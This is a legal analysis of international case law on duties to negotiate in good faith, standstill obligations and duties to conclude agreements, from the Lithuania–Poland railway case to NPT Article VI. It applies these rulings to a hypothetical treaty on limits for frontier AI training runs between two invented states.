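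The basic rule comes from a dispute over a railway. Before the First World War, trains ran from Vilna (now Vilnius) to the Baltic port of Libau. The war destroyed a section of the line near Vilna. Lithuania and Poland both claimed the city, a Polish general occupied it in 1920, and the section stayed closed for more than ten years. In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that the two governments start direct negotiations as soon as possible to establish good relations, and both accepted the resolution. They met at Königsberg in 1928 but made no progress on the railway. Lithuania said it would keep its part of the line closed until an arbitrator or a court had settled who owned Vilna.

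In *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a duty to negotiate "does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement". Poland had argued that Lithuania, by accepting a resolution that called for negotiations, had undertaken to reach an agreement and therefore to reopen a railway line. The Court found that the two governments had bound themselves to start negotiations and "to pursue them as far as possible", with the aim of concluding agreements, but that the resolution did not oblige Lithuania to reopen the line.

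The League had asked only whether Lithuania had to open the line, so the Court did not need to decide whether Lithuania had negotiated as far as possible. A later tribunal might well have asked whether a government is really negotiating about a railway if it will not change its position until someone rules on a dispute over a city.

Since neither side has to agree, one side could try to block the other by withholding its agreement. Spain tried this in a dispute over Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees. The lake drained into the River Carol, which flows into Spain, where farmers used the water for irrigation. France wanted to send the water down a different valley to generate electricity, then return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel before the river reached Spain. An 1866 agreement required France to give notice of such works and to safeguard the interests of both sides. Spain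 argued that France also needed Spain's consent.

In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), the Arbitral Tribunal rejected the argument that France needed Spain's agreement before carrying out works on French territory, because this would have given Spain a "right of veto". States do sometimes accept such a restriction, but the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence that they had. More often, states promise to seek an agreement without making their freedom to act depend on reaching one.

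France still had to take Spanish interests into account and make a real attempt to reconcile them with its own. The tribunal found that it had done so, mainly because its offers had changed so much. France first offered compensation but no water, then part of the water, and in 1954 all of it. In 1955 it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres. In 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for very dry years. The head of the Spanish delegation replied that it was useless to discuss amounts because any scheme that diverted the lake was unacceptable.

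The tribunal held that France could prefer its own scheme as long as it gave Spanish interests reasonable consideration. The two countries reached an agreement after the award. The International Water Law Project's *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* requires the French electricity company to return as much water as it diverts. France had offered this before the case began.

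The same reasoning would apply to a treaty that required states to negotiate before they trained a very large model. A rival could not block the training forever by refusing to agree, unless the treaty expressly required its consent.

### Going through the motions

The Lake Lanoux tribunal also listed conduct that would breach a duty to negotiate: breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, disregarding agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. A state could avoid most of these breaches by attending talks on time and politely refusing to agree. The ICJ addressed this possibility in the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases.

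Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed about how to divide the seabed off their coasts. The Danes and the Dutch wanted an equidistance line, which gives each point on the seabed to the nearest coast. This suited them because the German coast curves inward between theirs. The three states asked the Court only for the legal principles and, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, undertook to draw the boundaries themselves from those principles. The Court ruled by eleven votes to six that equidistance was not compulsory and that the parties had to negotiate.

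The Court required the parties to hold "meaningful" negotiations, not a round of talks held as a formality before one of them automatically claimed its preferred line. In a passage that Mik quotes, the Court said that negotiations are not meaningful when either side "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". A state must therefore be open to changing its position, but the Court did not say that the state must change it.

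In 1972 an arbitral tribunal seemed to ask for more. Greece had claims against Germany that went back to the decisions of a mixed tribunal after the First World War, and the 1953 London agreement on Germany's external debts provided for further talks on them. Mik reports that the tribunal expected each side to seek a compromise, "even if that meant the relinquishment of strongly held positions earlier taken", rather than wait for the other's "complete capitulation".

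The tribunal also concluded that the two governments' dealings since signing the agreement did not amount to negotiation. They had mostly exchanged letters, and had discussed the claims in person only during talks on other subjects. Germany had rejected the claims from the outset, giving reasons, and Greece had refused to reconsider its position.

Mik takes this award to mean that a duty to negotiate requires real concessions. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since France kept its basic plan for Lake Lanoux and still met its duty to negotiate. The 1972 tribunal was interpreting a particular promise. Greece and Germany had already rejected each other's arguments when they agreed to talk again, so the promise would have meant nothing if each could just repeat them.

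*Kuwait v. Aminoil*, an arbitration that ended in 1982, arose after Kuwait sought a larger share of an American oil company's revenue, the talks failed, and Kuwait took over the company's concession in 1977. The tribunal listed what a duty to negotiate includes: good faith, talks sustained for a period that suits the circumstances, awareness of the other side's interests, and a persistent search for an acceptable compromise. The award has less authority in disputes between governments because it concerned a company's contract, but its list is close to what tribunals have required of states.

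The *Aminoil* tribunal repeated that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree", but added that the duty can involve fairly precise requirements within a well-defined legal framework. An AI treaty could provide such a framework by setting the subjects of the talks, meeting dates and a deadline for replies.

### How to prove bad faith

Chile and Peru made peace in 1883 after the War of the Pacific. Under their treaty, Chile would hold the provinces of Tacna and Arica for ten years, after which the inhabitants would vote on which country to belong to. The country that won the vote would pay the other ten million pesos. The treaty left the rules for the vote to a later protocol and set no deadline for agreeing on one. Almost forty years later there was still no protocol, and the two governments asked the president of the United States to decide whether the vote should go ahead.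 Peru argued that it was no longer bound by the arrangement because Chile had deliberately prevented the vote.

President Calvin Coolidge rejected this in *Tacna-Arica question* (1925, Reports of International Arbitral Awards). He treated the promise to make a protocol as, in substance, a promise to negotiate one in good faith. Each side could propose terms that suited it and oppose terms that did not. Peru therefore had to prove that Chile had a "purpose to prevent any reasonable agreement", not just that it had refused particular proposals. Circumstantial evidence could be enough, but it had to be "clear and convincing" and compel the conclusion. Coolidge thought that a charge against a nation's honour should be no easier to prove than one against a private person's reputation.

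The record of nearly 6,000 pages did not show such a purpose. Chile had restarted the talks several times, and in 1910 it sent Peru a detailed plan for the vote, but Peru never replied. Many of the delays had ordinary political causes, such as a cabinet crisis, a revolution and the death of a president. Chile's envoy once went home because Peru had accepted and then declined a bronze wreath for the tomb of Peru's war dead.

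Peru's strongest argument rested on a protocol it signed with Chile in 1898. The protocol settled everything except who could vote and whether the ballot would be secret, and it left those two questions to the Queen of Spain. Peru approved the protocol and so did Chile's Senate, but Chile's Chamber of Deputies did not. Coolidge held that the Chilean legislature had as much right to reject the protocol as the executive had to negotiate it.

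His ruling would protect the United States in AI talks, because a US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty in the constitutional sense. An administration that negotiated a limit on training runs and then lost the vote would not have breached its duty to negotiate. Other governments would have a case only if they could show that the administration never wanted a limit and was counting on the Senate to reject it.

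### Sixteen years of talks about a name

In *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the International Court of Justice gathered these standards in a single paragraph and applied them to a dispute between Greece and North Macedonia, as the country has been called since 2019. It became independent as the Republic of Macedonia when Yugoslavia broke up. Greece objected to the name because its own northern region is called Macedonia and it suspected its new neighbour of wanting that territory. The United Nations admitted the country in 1993 under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia".

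In the Interim Accord of 1995, Greece and what is now North Macedonia agreed to continue negotiating under UN auspices about the latter's name. Greece also promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. In 2008 Greece objected to North Macedonia joining NATO. North Macedonia sued, and the International Court of Justice found by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken its promise. Greece had argued that North Macedonia breached the accord first by failing to negotiate in good faith, so Greece had to prove that failure.

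The clause on negotiation did not mention good faith, but the Court treated good faith as implicit and combined the earlier rulings on what it requires. States must pursue talks as far as possible and make them meaningful, and they must not obstruct them by cutting off communication, causing unjustified delay or disregarding agreed procedures. They must also give reasonable regard to each other's interests, a rule the Court took from its 1974 judgment on fishing off Iceland. The Court adopted Coolidge's test that bad faith must be proved by "clear and convincing evidence".

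Greece mainly objected to what it called the "dual formula". It said North Macedonia would accept a compromise name only for dealings with Greece and wanted to remain the Republic of Macedonia for everyone else. Meanwhile, North Macedonia kept using that name and persuading other countries to recognise it. Greece argued that this left nothing to negotiate.

The International Court of Justice was not persuaded that sixteen years without an agreement proved a breach, because a court cannot measure good faith by the result. The Court said that inflexible public statements by political leaders on both sides raised concerns, but both states had shifted their positions. Greece had at first opposed any name that included "Macedonia", but in September 2007 it said it would accept the word as part of a compound name. North Macedonia had shown some openness to proposals other than the dual formula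 or the sole use of its constitutional name.

The most damaging fact for Greece was probably that it rejected a proposal the UN mediator made in March 2008, which North Macedonia was willing to put to a referendum. The mediator had suggested "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)" as the name for all purposes, which would have ended the dual formula. He had also said that both sides were negotiating in earnest before the NATO summit.

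Emmanuel Roucounas, the judge Greece chose for the case, thought the majority had left out the best evidence. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Roucounas* quotes North Macedonia's prime minister, who said in November 2007 that the country could not accept a different name for international use and that "we cannot discuss it". A year later, its president told parliament that successive governments had taken part actively in the UN talks, but "our position was always the same and unchanged". The president described this as half of a strategy that no government had publicly announced. The other half was to keep increasing the number of countries that recognised the constitutional name.

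The judgment cites neither statement, yet it quotes Greek ministers word for word, as Roucounas complained. He pointed out that in 1986 the Court had given particular weight to senior politicians' statements acknowledging facts unfavourable to their own state. He also asked why the two states would need years of mediation to find a name for use only between themselves, when they had already settled that question for the time being in 1995.

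The dissent's evidence is strong. The president said that the government had attended the talks without ever changing its position, which is almost exactly what the Court ruled out in 1969, and the majority should have dealt with the speech. The dissent's conclusion is less convincing, because politicians often tell parliament that they have conceded nothing even when their negotiators have. The speech is also hard to reconcile with the offer to hold a referendum on a new name for all purposes. A sceptic could reply that a government risks little by offering a referendum if it expects voters to say no. That may be so, but Coolidge's test excludes disputable inferences of this kind.

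The talks succeeded in 2018, when the two governments agreed on the name "North Macedonia" for all purposes. A long deadlock can therefore end, but the agreement does not show that both sides had been sincere all along, because a new government had taken office in Skopje the year before.

### Does the duty catch only clumsy governments?

A government that wants to stall can attend every meeting, revise its proposals slightly each time, and blame elections or its parliament for the delays, while its real instructions will be in classified files. Such a government is not clearly in breach under any of these rulings, and the test for bad faith resolves doubts in its favour. On this view, the duty constrains only governments careless enough to reveal that they are stalling. The problem would be worse in AI negotiations than in the dispute between Greece and its neighbour, where the subject stayed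 the same through sixteen years of argument. A state whose laboratories are ahead could gain a lot from a single year of delay.

However, the other side can prove many breaches without knowing anybody's motives. If a government refuses to meet, insists on a precondition that the treaty does not contain, or ignores an agreed procedure, letters and minutes will show it. Mik treats the duty to open negotiations as an obligation of result, which a state breaches by openly refusing to start, delaying without justification, or letting an agreed date pass. The 1972 tribunal likewise relied on the governments' communications to conclude that Greece and Germany had not negotiated. In 2011 the ICJ applied its strict test to proof of bad faith. A state that complains of a missed deadline can therefore argue that it has to prove only that the deadline passed without a good reason, although the Court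 did not expressly draw that distinction.

The duty to negotiate can stop the cruder forms of stalling, but it does much less about skilful stalling, because a patient government with good lawyers will avoid clear breaches. Such a government must still attend talks, answer letters and make some proposals, and the other side may accept one of them. A neutral mediator also makes pretence riskier, since the mediator sees what each side offers in private and a court may rely on the mediator's account.

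### A log of AI talks

Arcadia and Ruritania are two invented states with a treaty on frontier AI. They have undertaken to negotiate in good faith on limits for large training runs and on ways to verify them, including inspections of data centres. Their delegations must meet every three months, and each side must answer a written proposal within sixty days. Ruritania has the larger AI industry. This is how a tribunal would probably judge their first eighteen months:

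- January: Ruritania misses the opening meeting because its government has just fallen, and offers a date in March. This is not a breach. Coolidge did not hold a cabinet crisis or a revolution against either side, and Ruritania has given a reason and a new date.
- June: Ruritania misses another meeting, gives no reason, and leaves three letters unanswered until October. This probably is a breach. Abnormal delay and disregard of agreed procedures are both on the Lake Lanoux tribunal's list, and the treaty's timetable makes them easy to prove.
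- October: Ruritania returns, but says that it will not discuss inspections now or later. This is the clearest breach in the log, because the treaty names inspections as a subject of the talks. Ruritania may oppose every inspection plan that Arcadia puts forward, just as Chile could oppose voting rules it disliked, but it has to consider them. It would have a better defence if the treaty mentioned only "verification", since it could then offer other methods.
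- November to May: Arcadia proposes a compute limit that only Ruritania's laboratories exceed. Ruritania suggests a higher limit combined with compulsory reporting. Arcadia sends back its original text three times and never comments on the counterproposal. Repeating a proposal is not wrong in itself, and France kept its basic scheme for Lake Lanoux to the end. But France improved its terms and compared its scheme with alternatives, whereas Arcadia has done neither. It is probably in breach of the rule that talks must be meaningful, as well as the sixty-day rule. Its best defence would be evidence that its experts had studied the higher limit and found it unsafe.
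- February: Arcadia asks how much computing power Ruritania's largest data centres have, and Ruritania replies that the figures are classified. That is lawful if the treaty does not require disclosure, because a state may protect real secrets while it negotiates. Arcadia then suggests approximate ranges, or a neutral expert who would see the figures and report only whether they exceed a threshold. Ruritania rejects both without explanation and offers nothing else. The secrecy now looks more like a way to prevent any reasonable agreement, but a tribunal would want further evidence, since an honest government might also be very cautious with such data.
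- April: Ruritania's defence minister says on television that foreign inspectors will never enter the country's data centres. The statement is not a breach in itself. In 2011 the ICJ gave more weight to what happened in the talks than to what politicians said in public. Here, though, the statement matches Ruritania's position in the talks, so it would strengthen Arcadia's case.
- June: The negotiators agree on a limit without inspections, and Arcadia's parliament votes it down. This is no more a breach than the Chilean vote on the 1898 protocol. Arcadia still has to return to the talks, because losing the vote does not end its duty to negotiate.

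A tribunal would also consider the whole record, and later conduct could change how it saw the earlier entries. If Ruritania came back in July with its own inspection plan, Arcadia could still complain about the four months of silence, but it would find it hard to prove that Ruritania had meant to prevent any agreement. Arcadia's own conduct would also count against it. When Greece accused its neighbour of intransigence, the Court noted that Greece itself had rejected the mediator's compromise.

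## Restraint while negotiations continue

Ruritania could have attended every meeting, answered every letter on time, and still spent those eighteen months training the models that the delegations were trying to limit. A standstill duty addresses this problem by obliging a state not to take steps that would prejudice an agreement still under negotiation. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention does not cover states that are still negotiating, so a standstill duty usually has to come from an existing treaty between them.

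### Two pulp mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty called the Statute of the River Uruguay, a state that plans major works must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to decide whether they might seriously damage the other state's interests. If the commission finds that they might, or cannot decide, the state must send its neighbour the plans. The neighbour has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate, and either can then take the dispute to the ICJ.

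Uruguay did not follow this procedure for two pulp mills near Fray Bentos. It gave initial environmental authorisations to a Spanish company, ENCE, in October 2003 and to a Finnish company, Botnia, in February 2005, each time before sending Argentina the environmental assessment. In May 2005 the two governments set up a technical group to settle the dispute within 180 days. The group met 12 times between August 2005 and January 2006. In the meantime Uruguay authorised a port for the Botnia mill, then the mill's chimney and foundations, and then ground clearing for the ENCE mill. By 3 February 2006 both governments had declared that the talks had failed, and Argentina sued in May. ENCE abandoned its site, but Botnia's mill began operating in November 2007, more than two years before the judgment.

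In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform the river commission, to notify Argentina and to negotiate. The treaty between the two states, the 1975 Statute, does not expressly ban construction during negotiations. The Court inferred the ban from the treaty's purpose and from an article that allows work to go ahead if the other state does not object. It reasoned that negotiations "would no longer have any purpose" if a state could authorise or start a project before the procedure had finished. Uruguay argued that the foundations were only preparatory work, but the Court treated them as part of building the mill.

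Uruguay also pointed out that the companies had told the commission about the mills, but the ICJ held that this could not replace notice from the state. If an AI treaty required governments to give notice of large training runs, a laboratory's public announcement would probably not satisfy the duty either.

Argentina also argued that Uruguay had to wait for the Court's ruling before building, even once the negotiation period had ended. Uruguay replied that this would give Argentina a veto, much as Spain had wanted over Lake Lanoux. The ICJ found that the Statute neither prohibited building after the talks had failed nor made the Court responsible for deciding whether the mills should go ahead. Uruguay could therefore "proceed with construction at its own risk", and its breach ended on 3 February 2006.

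Argentina asked the ICJ to order Uruguay to dismantle the Botnia mill. The Court refused, because Uruguay had been free to build the mill once the negotiation period ended and Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river in breach of the Statute. The Court held, by thirteen votes to one, that declaring Uruguay's procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina. It also rejected Argentina's claim for compensation and saw no need for Uruguay to guarantee that it would follow the procedure in future.

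This is a weak deterrent. Uruguay let work on the mill start months too early and lost on that point, but it kept the mill. A state might benefit much more from a few months' gain on a rival in AI than Uruguay did from its early start. Uruguay did run some risk, since the Court might have ordered the mill dismantled if Uruguay had also broken the pollution rules.

It is unclear how far the *Pulp Mills* ruling extends to other treaties. The argument for applying it widely is that the Court relied on good faith and on its 1969 rule that negotiations must be meaningful, both of which apply to any duty to negotiate. But Uruguay had conceded that international law requires a state to hold back its project during negotiations, and disputed only whether this covered preparatory work. The Court could also rely on the treaty's detailed procedure, which included deadlines. If an AI treaty said only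 that the parties "shall negotiate in good faith", a tribunal might still find a breach if a government rushed through the exact project under discussion, but would be much less likely to find one if the government did anything less.

### Drilling in disputed waters

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains an express standstill duty. It gives coastal states rights over the resources of the sea up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and over the seabed of their continental shelf. Neighbouring states often have overlapping claims and can take decades to agree on a boundary. In the meantime, Articles 74(3) and 83(3) require them to make every effort to agree on practical interim arrangements and "not to jeopardize or hamper the reaching of the final agreement".

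Guyana and Suriname both claimed an area off the north coast of South America. As International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname Arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* recounts, Guyana gave the company CGX the right to look for oil there, and in 1999 CGX carried out seismic tests, which use sound waves to map the rock below the seabed. In June 2000 CGX brought in a drilling rig. Two Surinamese navy boats arrived after midnight and ordered the rig to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences, and the crew left.

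In 2007, the arbitral tribunal in *Guyana/Suriname* distinguished activities that could permanently change the seabed, such as exploratory drilling, from those that normally do not, such as seismic surveys. It found that Guyana breached the standstill duty by allowing the drilling, but not by allowing the surveys. Suriname also breached the duty, by threatening force to remove the rig. The officer who ordered the rig to leave testified that he had no instructions to use force and no suitable weapons, but the tribunal still considered his words a threat. It also rejected Suriname's defence that it was responding to Guyana's breach, because a state may not use or threaten force for that purpose. Suriname could instead have started legal proceedings and asked for an urgent order.

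Ten years later, in *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2017), a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) applied the rule much more leniently. Ghana had drilled for oil in waters that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed, while the two governments held ten meetings about the boundary between 2008 and 2014. The chamber described the duty not to jeopardise an agreement as an obligation of conduct, and found no breach because Ghana had eventually stopped new drilling, after the chamber ordered it to in 2015. The chamber had also just awarded the drilled area to Ghana, so the drilling fell outside "the Ivorian maritime area", the only area covered by Côte d'Ivoire's complaint. It added that Ghana should preferably have stopped when Côte d'Ivoire first asked.

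Côte d'Ivoire's claim about interim arrangements also failed. It had asked Ghana to stop drilling but had never proposed an arrangement, so the ITLOS chamber held that it could not complain that Ghana had failed to negotiate one. A state worried about a rival's AI projects should therefore propose specific interim terms in writing, as well as asking the rival to stop.

One member of the chamber, Jin-Hyun Paik, voted with the majority only because of how Côte d'Ivoire had worded its claim. Paik (2017) points out in *Separate Opinion of Judge Paik* that there had been at least 30 drilling operations between 2010 and 2014, and that Ghana had stepped up its activity despite repeated protests. He thought it reasonable to assume that such large investments left Ghana little room to compromise. In his view, neither obeying a court order in 2015 nor winning the area excused what Ghana had done before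 the order.

Paik has the better argument. The standstill duty protects the negotiations, and while they continue nobody knows who will get the disputed area. If a state can escape the duty by winning later, a government that is confident of its claim has little reason to hold back.

Somalia, like Côte d'Ivoire, failed in its complaint, which concerned Kenya's oil exploration in the Indian Ocean. In *Maritime Delimitation (Judgment)* (2021), the ICJ considered only Kenya's conduct after 2009, the year in which it found that the boundary dispute had been established. It described oil concessions and seismic surveys as "transitory" and found no proof that they had hampered an agreement. Drilling, by contrast, could permanently change the seabed, but Somalia could not show that any had taken place in the disputed area after 2009. A Kenyan government map showed four wells from those years, all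 far south of the line Somalia claimed. Two company documents mentioned drilling into the seabed but did not give the exact location. The ICJ also took into account that the two states had negotiated in 2014, and that in 2016 Kenya had suspended its activities and offered interim arrangements.

An AI standstill would raise even harder problems of proof. A drilling rig is visible from a ship or a satellite. Satellite images can also show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving customers.

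### What would count as permanent change in AI?

Permanent physical change is a poor test of which AI activities states should avoid during negotiations, because a data centre permanently changes the land but can be switched off, while publishing a model changes nothing physical and can't be reversed. The sea cases suggest asking instead whether a later agreement could still undo the step, and whether the step has left either side with less reason to agree. Paik's view supports the second question, because he treated permanent physical change as one factor among several and thought that even less invasive activities could endanger an agreement by causing serious tension.

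Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania had added the law of the sea wording to their treaty, so that neither could jeopardise or hamper an agreement on limits for large training runs and ways to verify them. No international court has ruled on such a case, so the following judgments rest on analogy.

**Building a data centre.** Ruritania starts work on the largest data centre in the world. Its lawyers would argue that the building would not prevent a limit on training, because its owner could use it to run existing models and inspectors could check it later. Arcadia would answer that the ICJ treated even the foundations of a pulp mill as part of the forbidden project, and that a government whose companies have spent billions on chips will find it harder to accept a low limit. Ruritania should usually win, because the talks concern training, not buildings. Arcadia would have a much stronger case if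 the talks covered total computing capacity, or if Ruritania designed the site to make inspection impossible. A tribunal might treat a half-finished data centre more leniently than one just begun. In 2015 the ITLOS chamber let Ghana continue work on wells it had already drilled, partly because stopping would have been very expensive.

A Ruritanian laboratory trains a model with five times the compute of any earlier one. Ruritania could argue that the result is only a file, which the laboratory can lock away or delete if the two states agree on a limit. It could also compare the run to a seismic survey, which produces information without altering the seabed.

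The comparison with a survey is weaker than it looks. Paik recounts that in 2015 the chamber in the Ghana case accepted that acquiring and using information about a disputed area's resources could cause irreversible prejudice. Deleting a model does not remove what its developers learned from training it, and Arcadia could not be sure that they had deleted every copy. A run above both sides' proposed limits would therefore probably be a breach, a run below both probably would not, and the outcome for a run between them would be hard to predict.

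Ruritania's best defence might be the one Ghana used, that its activities continued the status quo. AI companies have trained larger and larger models for years. A tribunal would have to decide whether the status quo is the present size of training runs or their present rate of growth. If it is the rate of growth, Ruritania could continue much as before.

**Releasing model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose a Ruritanian company publishes the weights of its best model. The release is the closest equivalent to drilling, because neither government can retrieve the copies, but irreversibility alone does not make it a breach. The talks concern training limits, which the two states could still agree on, and Arcadia can download the model too. If similar models were already public,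 the release would change very little. Arcadia would have a strong case if the talks covered access to dangerous models and this one was clearly more capable than anything already available.

**Deploying a model in the armed forces.** Ruritania's army starts using a frontier model to plan operations. This seems less permanent than a release because the army can stop using the software, and Ruritania would say that a treaty on training limits has nothing to do with military use. Arcadia could reply that armies reorganise around new systems and become reluctant to give them up, and that its own generals will now demand the same technology. The deployment could damage the talks more than a new data centre would. A tribunal would still probably find no breach, because the link to training limits is indirect and Arcadia would struggle to prove what a foreign army was doing. The result might change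 if Arcadia could show that the deployment had led directly to the collapse of the talks.

### What a binding standstill must specify

A general promise not to jeopardise an agreement has some value because it covers conduct nobody predicted. But these four cases show how much it leaves to a tribunal's judgment, and a government will be tempted to resolve every doubt in its own favour. A treaty therefore needs to specify which activity it restricts, for how long, and what happens if the talks fail.

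The activity should be something the other side can detect and measure, such as training runs above a stated amount of compute. The treaty must also cover private companies. Uruguay breached its duty by authorising the mills, but a government that doesn't require laboratories to get a permit before training a model could not breach its duty in that way. The duty should therefore require each government to prevent the activity on its territory, and the treaty should say what happens to projects already under way.

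The period of restraint needs a start date that does not depend on when a dispute arose, since states can disagree about that, as Somalia and Kenya did in court. It also needs an end date. Otherwise, the state that is behind in AI could keep its rival restrained by prolonging the talks, and a leading state would be unlikely to accept such a clause. But if the period is too short, the leading state can wait for it to expire. The parties could agree on a fixed period of perhaps a year, renewable only if both consent.

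If the treaty does not say what happens when talks fail, each state will probably be free to go ahead at its own risk, as in *Pulp Mills*. If the parties find that unacceptable, they could require several months' notice before either resumes the activity, or extend the standstill while an arbitrator considers the dispute. They should also decide who can declare that the talks have failed. Argentina and Uruguay declared this within three days of each other, but a state that benefits from a standstill might never admit that the talks are over.

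## Duties to reach a result: nuclear disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A standstill duty restrains states during negotiations but does not guarantee an agreement. States that want more certainty can promise in advance to conclude one. A duty to conclude an agreement is much stricter than a duty to negotiate, because honest effort is not enough to meet it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) contains one clear duty of this kind, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it contains another. The NPT entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

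The clear duty is in Article III(4). States without nuclear weapons "shall conclude agreements" with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state that joins late must start talks with the agency by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. North Korea joined in 1985 and had no agreement in force until 1992, so it was easy to see that it had missed the deadline. A duty to conclude works well here because the treaty settles what the agreement is for, and the IAEA has a standard text that it wants to sign.

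### The wording of Article VI

Article VI, the disputed provision, is a single sentence about disarmament:

- "Each of the Parties" covers every member, not just the five with nuclear weapons.
- "Undertakes" is the language of a binding duty.
- "To pursue negotiations in good faith" is the core of the promise. The verb is weaker than "conclude", and arguably weaker than "hold", since a state can pursue talks that its rivals refuse to attend.
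- "On effective measures" names no measure.
- "Cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" contains the article's only reference to time.
- "Nuclear disarmament" follows with no date and no definition.
- "A treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control" concerns conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. Only here does the article specify that the negotiations should be about a treaty.

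### The bargain of 1968

The first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT were identical and had no disarmament article. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, explains why governments added one. Most countries without nuclear weapons wanted to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb, but the treaty would also give five powers a privilege that nobody else had. India, Sweden and others proposed tying the promise not to acquire weapons to specific measures, including a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of weapons material, and cuts in existing arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made clear there would be no treaty on those terms.

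Mexico suggested the compromise in September 1967, when its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed a duty to pursue negotiations in good faith. He openly called it an "imperfect obligation", but thought that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing the treaty. In January 1968 the two superpowers added a version of Mexico's text to their draft, leaving out its list of specific aims. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, conceded that it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" to promise future agreements. Negotiators settled the final wording that March.

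States without nuclear weapons did get some compensation. The treaty would last only 25 years at first, and its members would review it every five years. British officials planned to tell the West Germans that these reviews would let the other states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear powers. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried to make a lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the other negotiators did not accept this. In 1995 the parties extended the NPT indefinitely, giving up the option of letting it expire.

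### The advisory opinion of 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). With the president's casting vote, the Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake.

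In paragraph 98 the Court reasoned that international law would suffer as long as states disagreed about the legal status of nuclear weapons, and that complete nuclear disarmament seemed the best way to end the disagreement. In paragraph 99 it held that the duty in Article VI goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct". The parties had to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. In paragraph 100 it described a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations", which formally concerned the 182 states then party to the treaty.

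In paragraphs 101 to 103 the Court cited support from outside the treaty. It pointed to the General Assembly's first resolution, of January 1946, which set up a commission to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons, and to a unanimous 1954 resolution that sought a convention to ban them completely. It also relied on the principle of good faith and on a 1995 Security Council resolution that urged "all States" to negotiate as Article VI provides. All fourteen judges then found that states must pursue in good faith, and "bring to a conclusion", negotiations on complete nuclear disarmament. They included Judge Oda, who had voted against answering the General Assembly at all.

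The Court gives little reasoning for such a large step and never explains how a promise to "pursue" negotiations includes a promise to conclude them. The resolutions of 1946 and 1954 show that governments wanted disarmament, which is different from promising to achieve it. Roscini (2015), in *The Cases against the Nuclear Weapons States*, also finds that the Court did not clearly explain its interpretation.

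John Burroughs, a lawyer who campaigns for nuclear abolition, offers a fuller justification in *Remarks of John Burroughs* (2026). He argues that the treaty clearly identifies the elimination of nuclear weapons as an aim and provides a path to it by stopping their spread, ending the arms race and then negotiating their removal. He also thinks the need to prevent a nuclear catastrophe influenced the judges. That seems likely, since they turned to disarmament straight after failing to settle whether using the weapons is always illegal.

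The International Court of Justice repeated its reading in 2018, with an entirely different set of judges, in Bolivia's case against Chile. It gave Article VI as an example of a clause in which the parties had gone beyond a duty to negotiate and accepted an "obligation to achieve a precise result". The remark did not affect the outcome of that case. Neither ruling binds the nuclear powers, but a government that wants a narrower reading would have to persuade the Court to abandon a reading it has given twice.

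### The case for effort alone

In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), the American official Christopher Ford argues in detail against the Court's reading. In his view, the article requires states only to pursue negotiations in good faith. American governments have long taken a similar view. Ford quotes the US negotiator Gerard Smith, who said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

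The best argument for this reading is that the drafters knew how to impose a firm duty. They used precise terms in the articles on proliferation, and Roscini points out that Article III(4) requires states to conclude agreements with specified characteristics. Article VI neither uses such precise terms nor requires states to conclude such agreements. The drafting history also supports this reading, since Sweden and Mexico both accepted that the treaty could not promise disarmament agreements.

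Ford also dismisses the Court's passage as a dictum, a remark on a question the Court had not been asked. Judge Schwebel used the same word, although he voted for the conclusion. The label is fair, but Ford's further suggestion that the Court may have exceeded its powers is weak, because the General Assembly's request mentioned the complete elimination of nuclear weapons and complaints about slow progress towards it.

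The most disputed part of Ford's case concerns the conditions for disarmament. The NPT's preamble refers to easing international tension and strengthening trust "in order to facilitate" disarmament, and to eliminating nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Ford infers that better relations between states should come first, that all countries share responsibility for them, and that the nuclear powers need not give up their last weapons before general disarmament. The United States later built a diplomatic initiative, Creating the Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, on much the same idea. Burroughs notes that Russia came close to making nuclear disarmament depend on general disarmament at the 2026 review conference.

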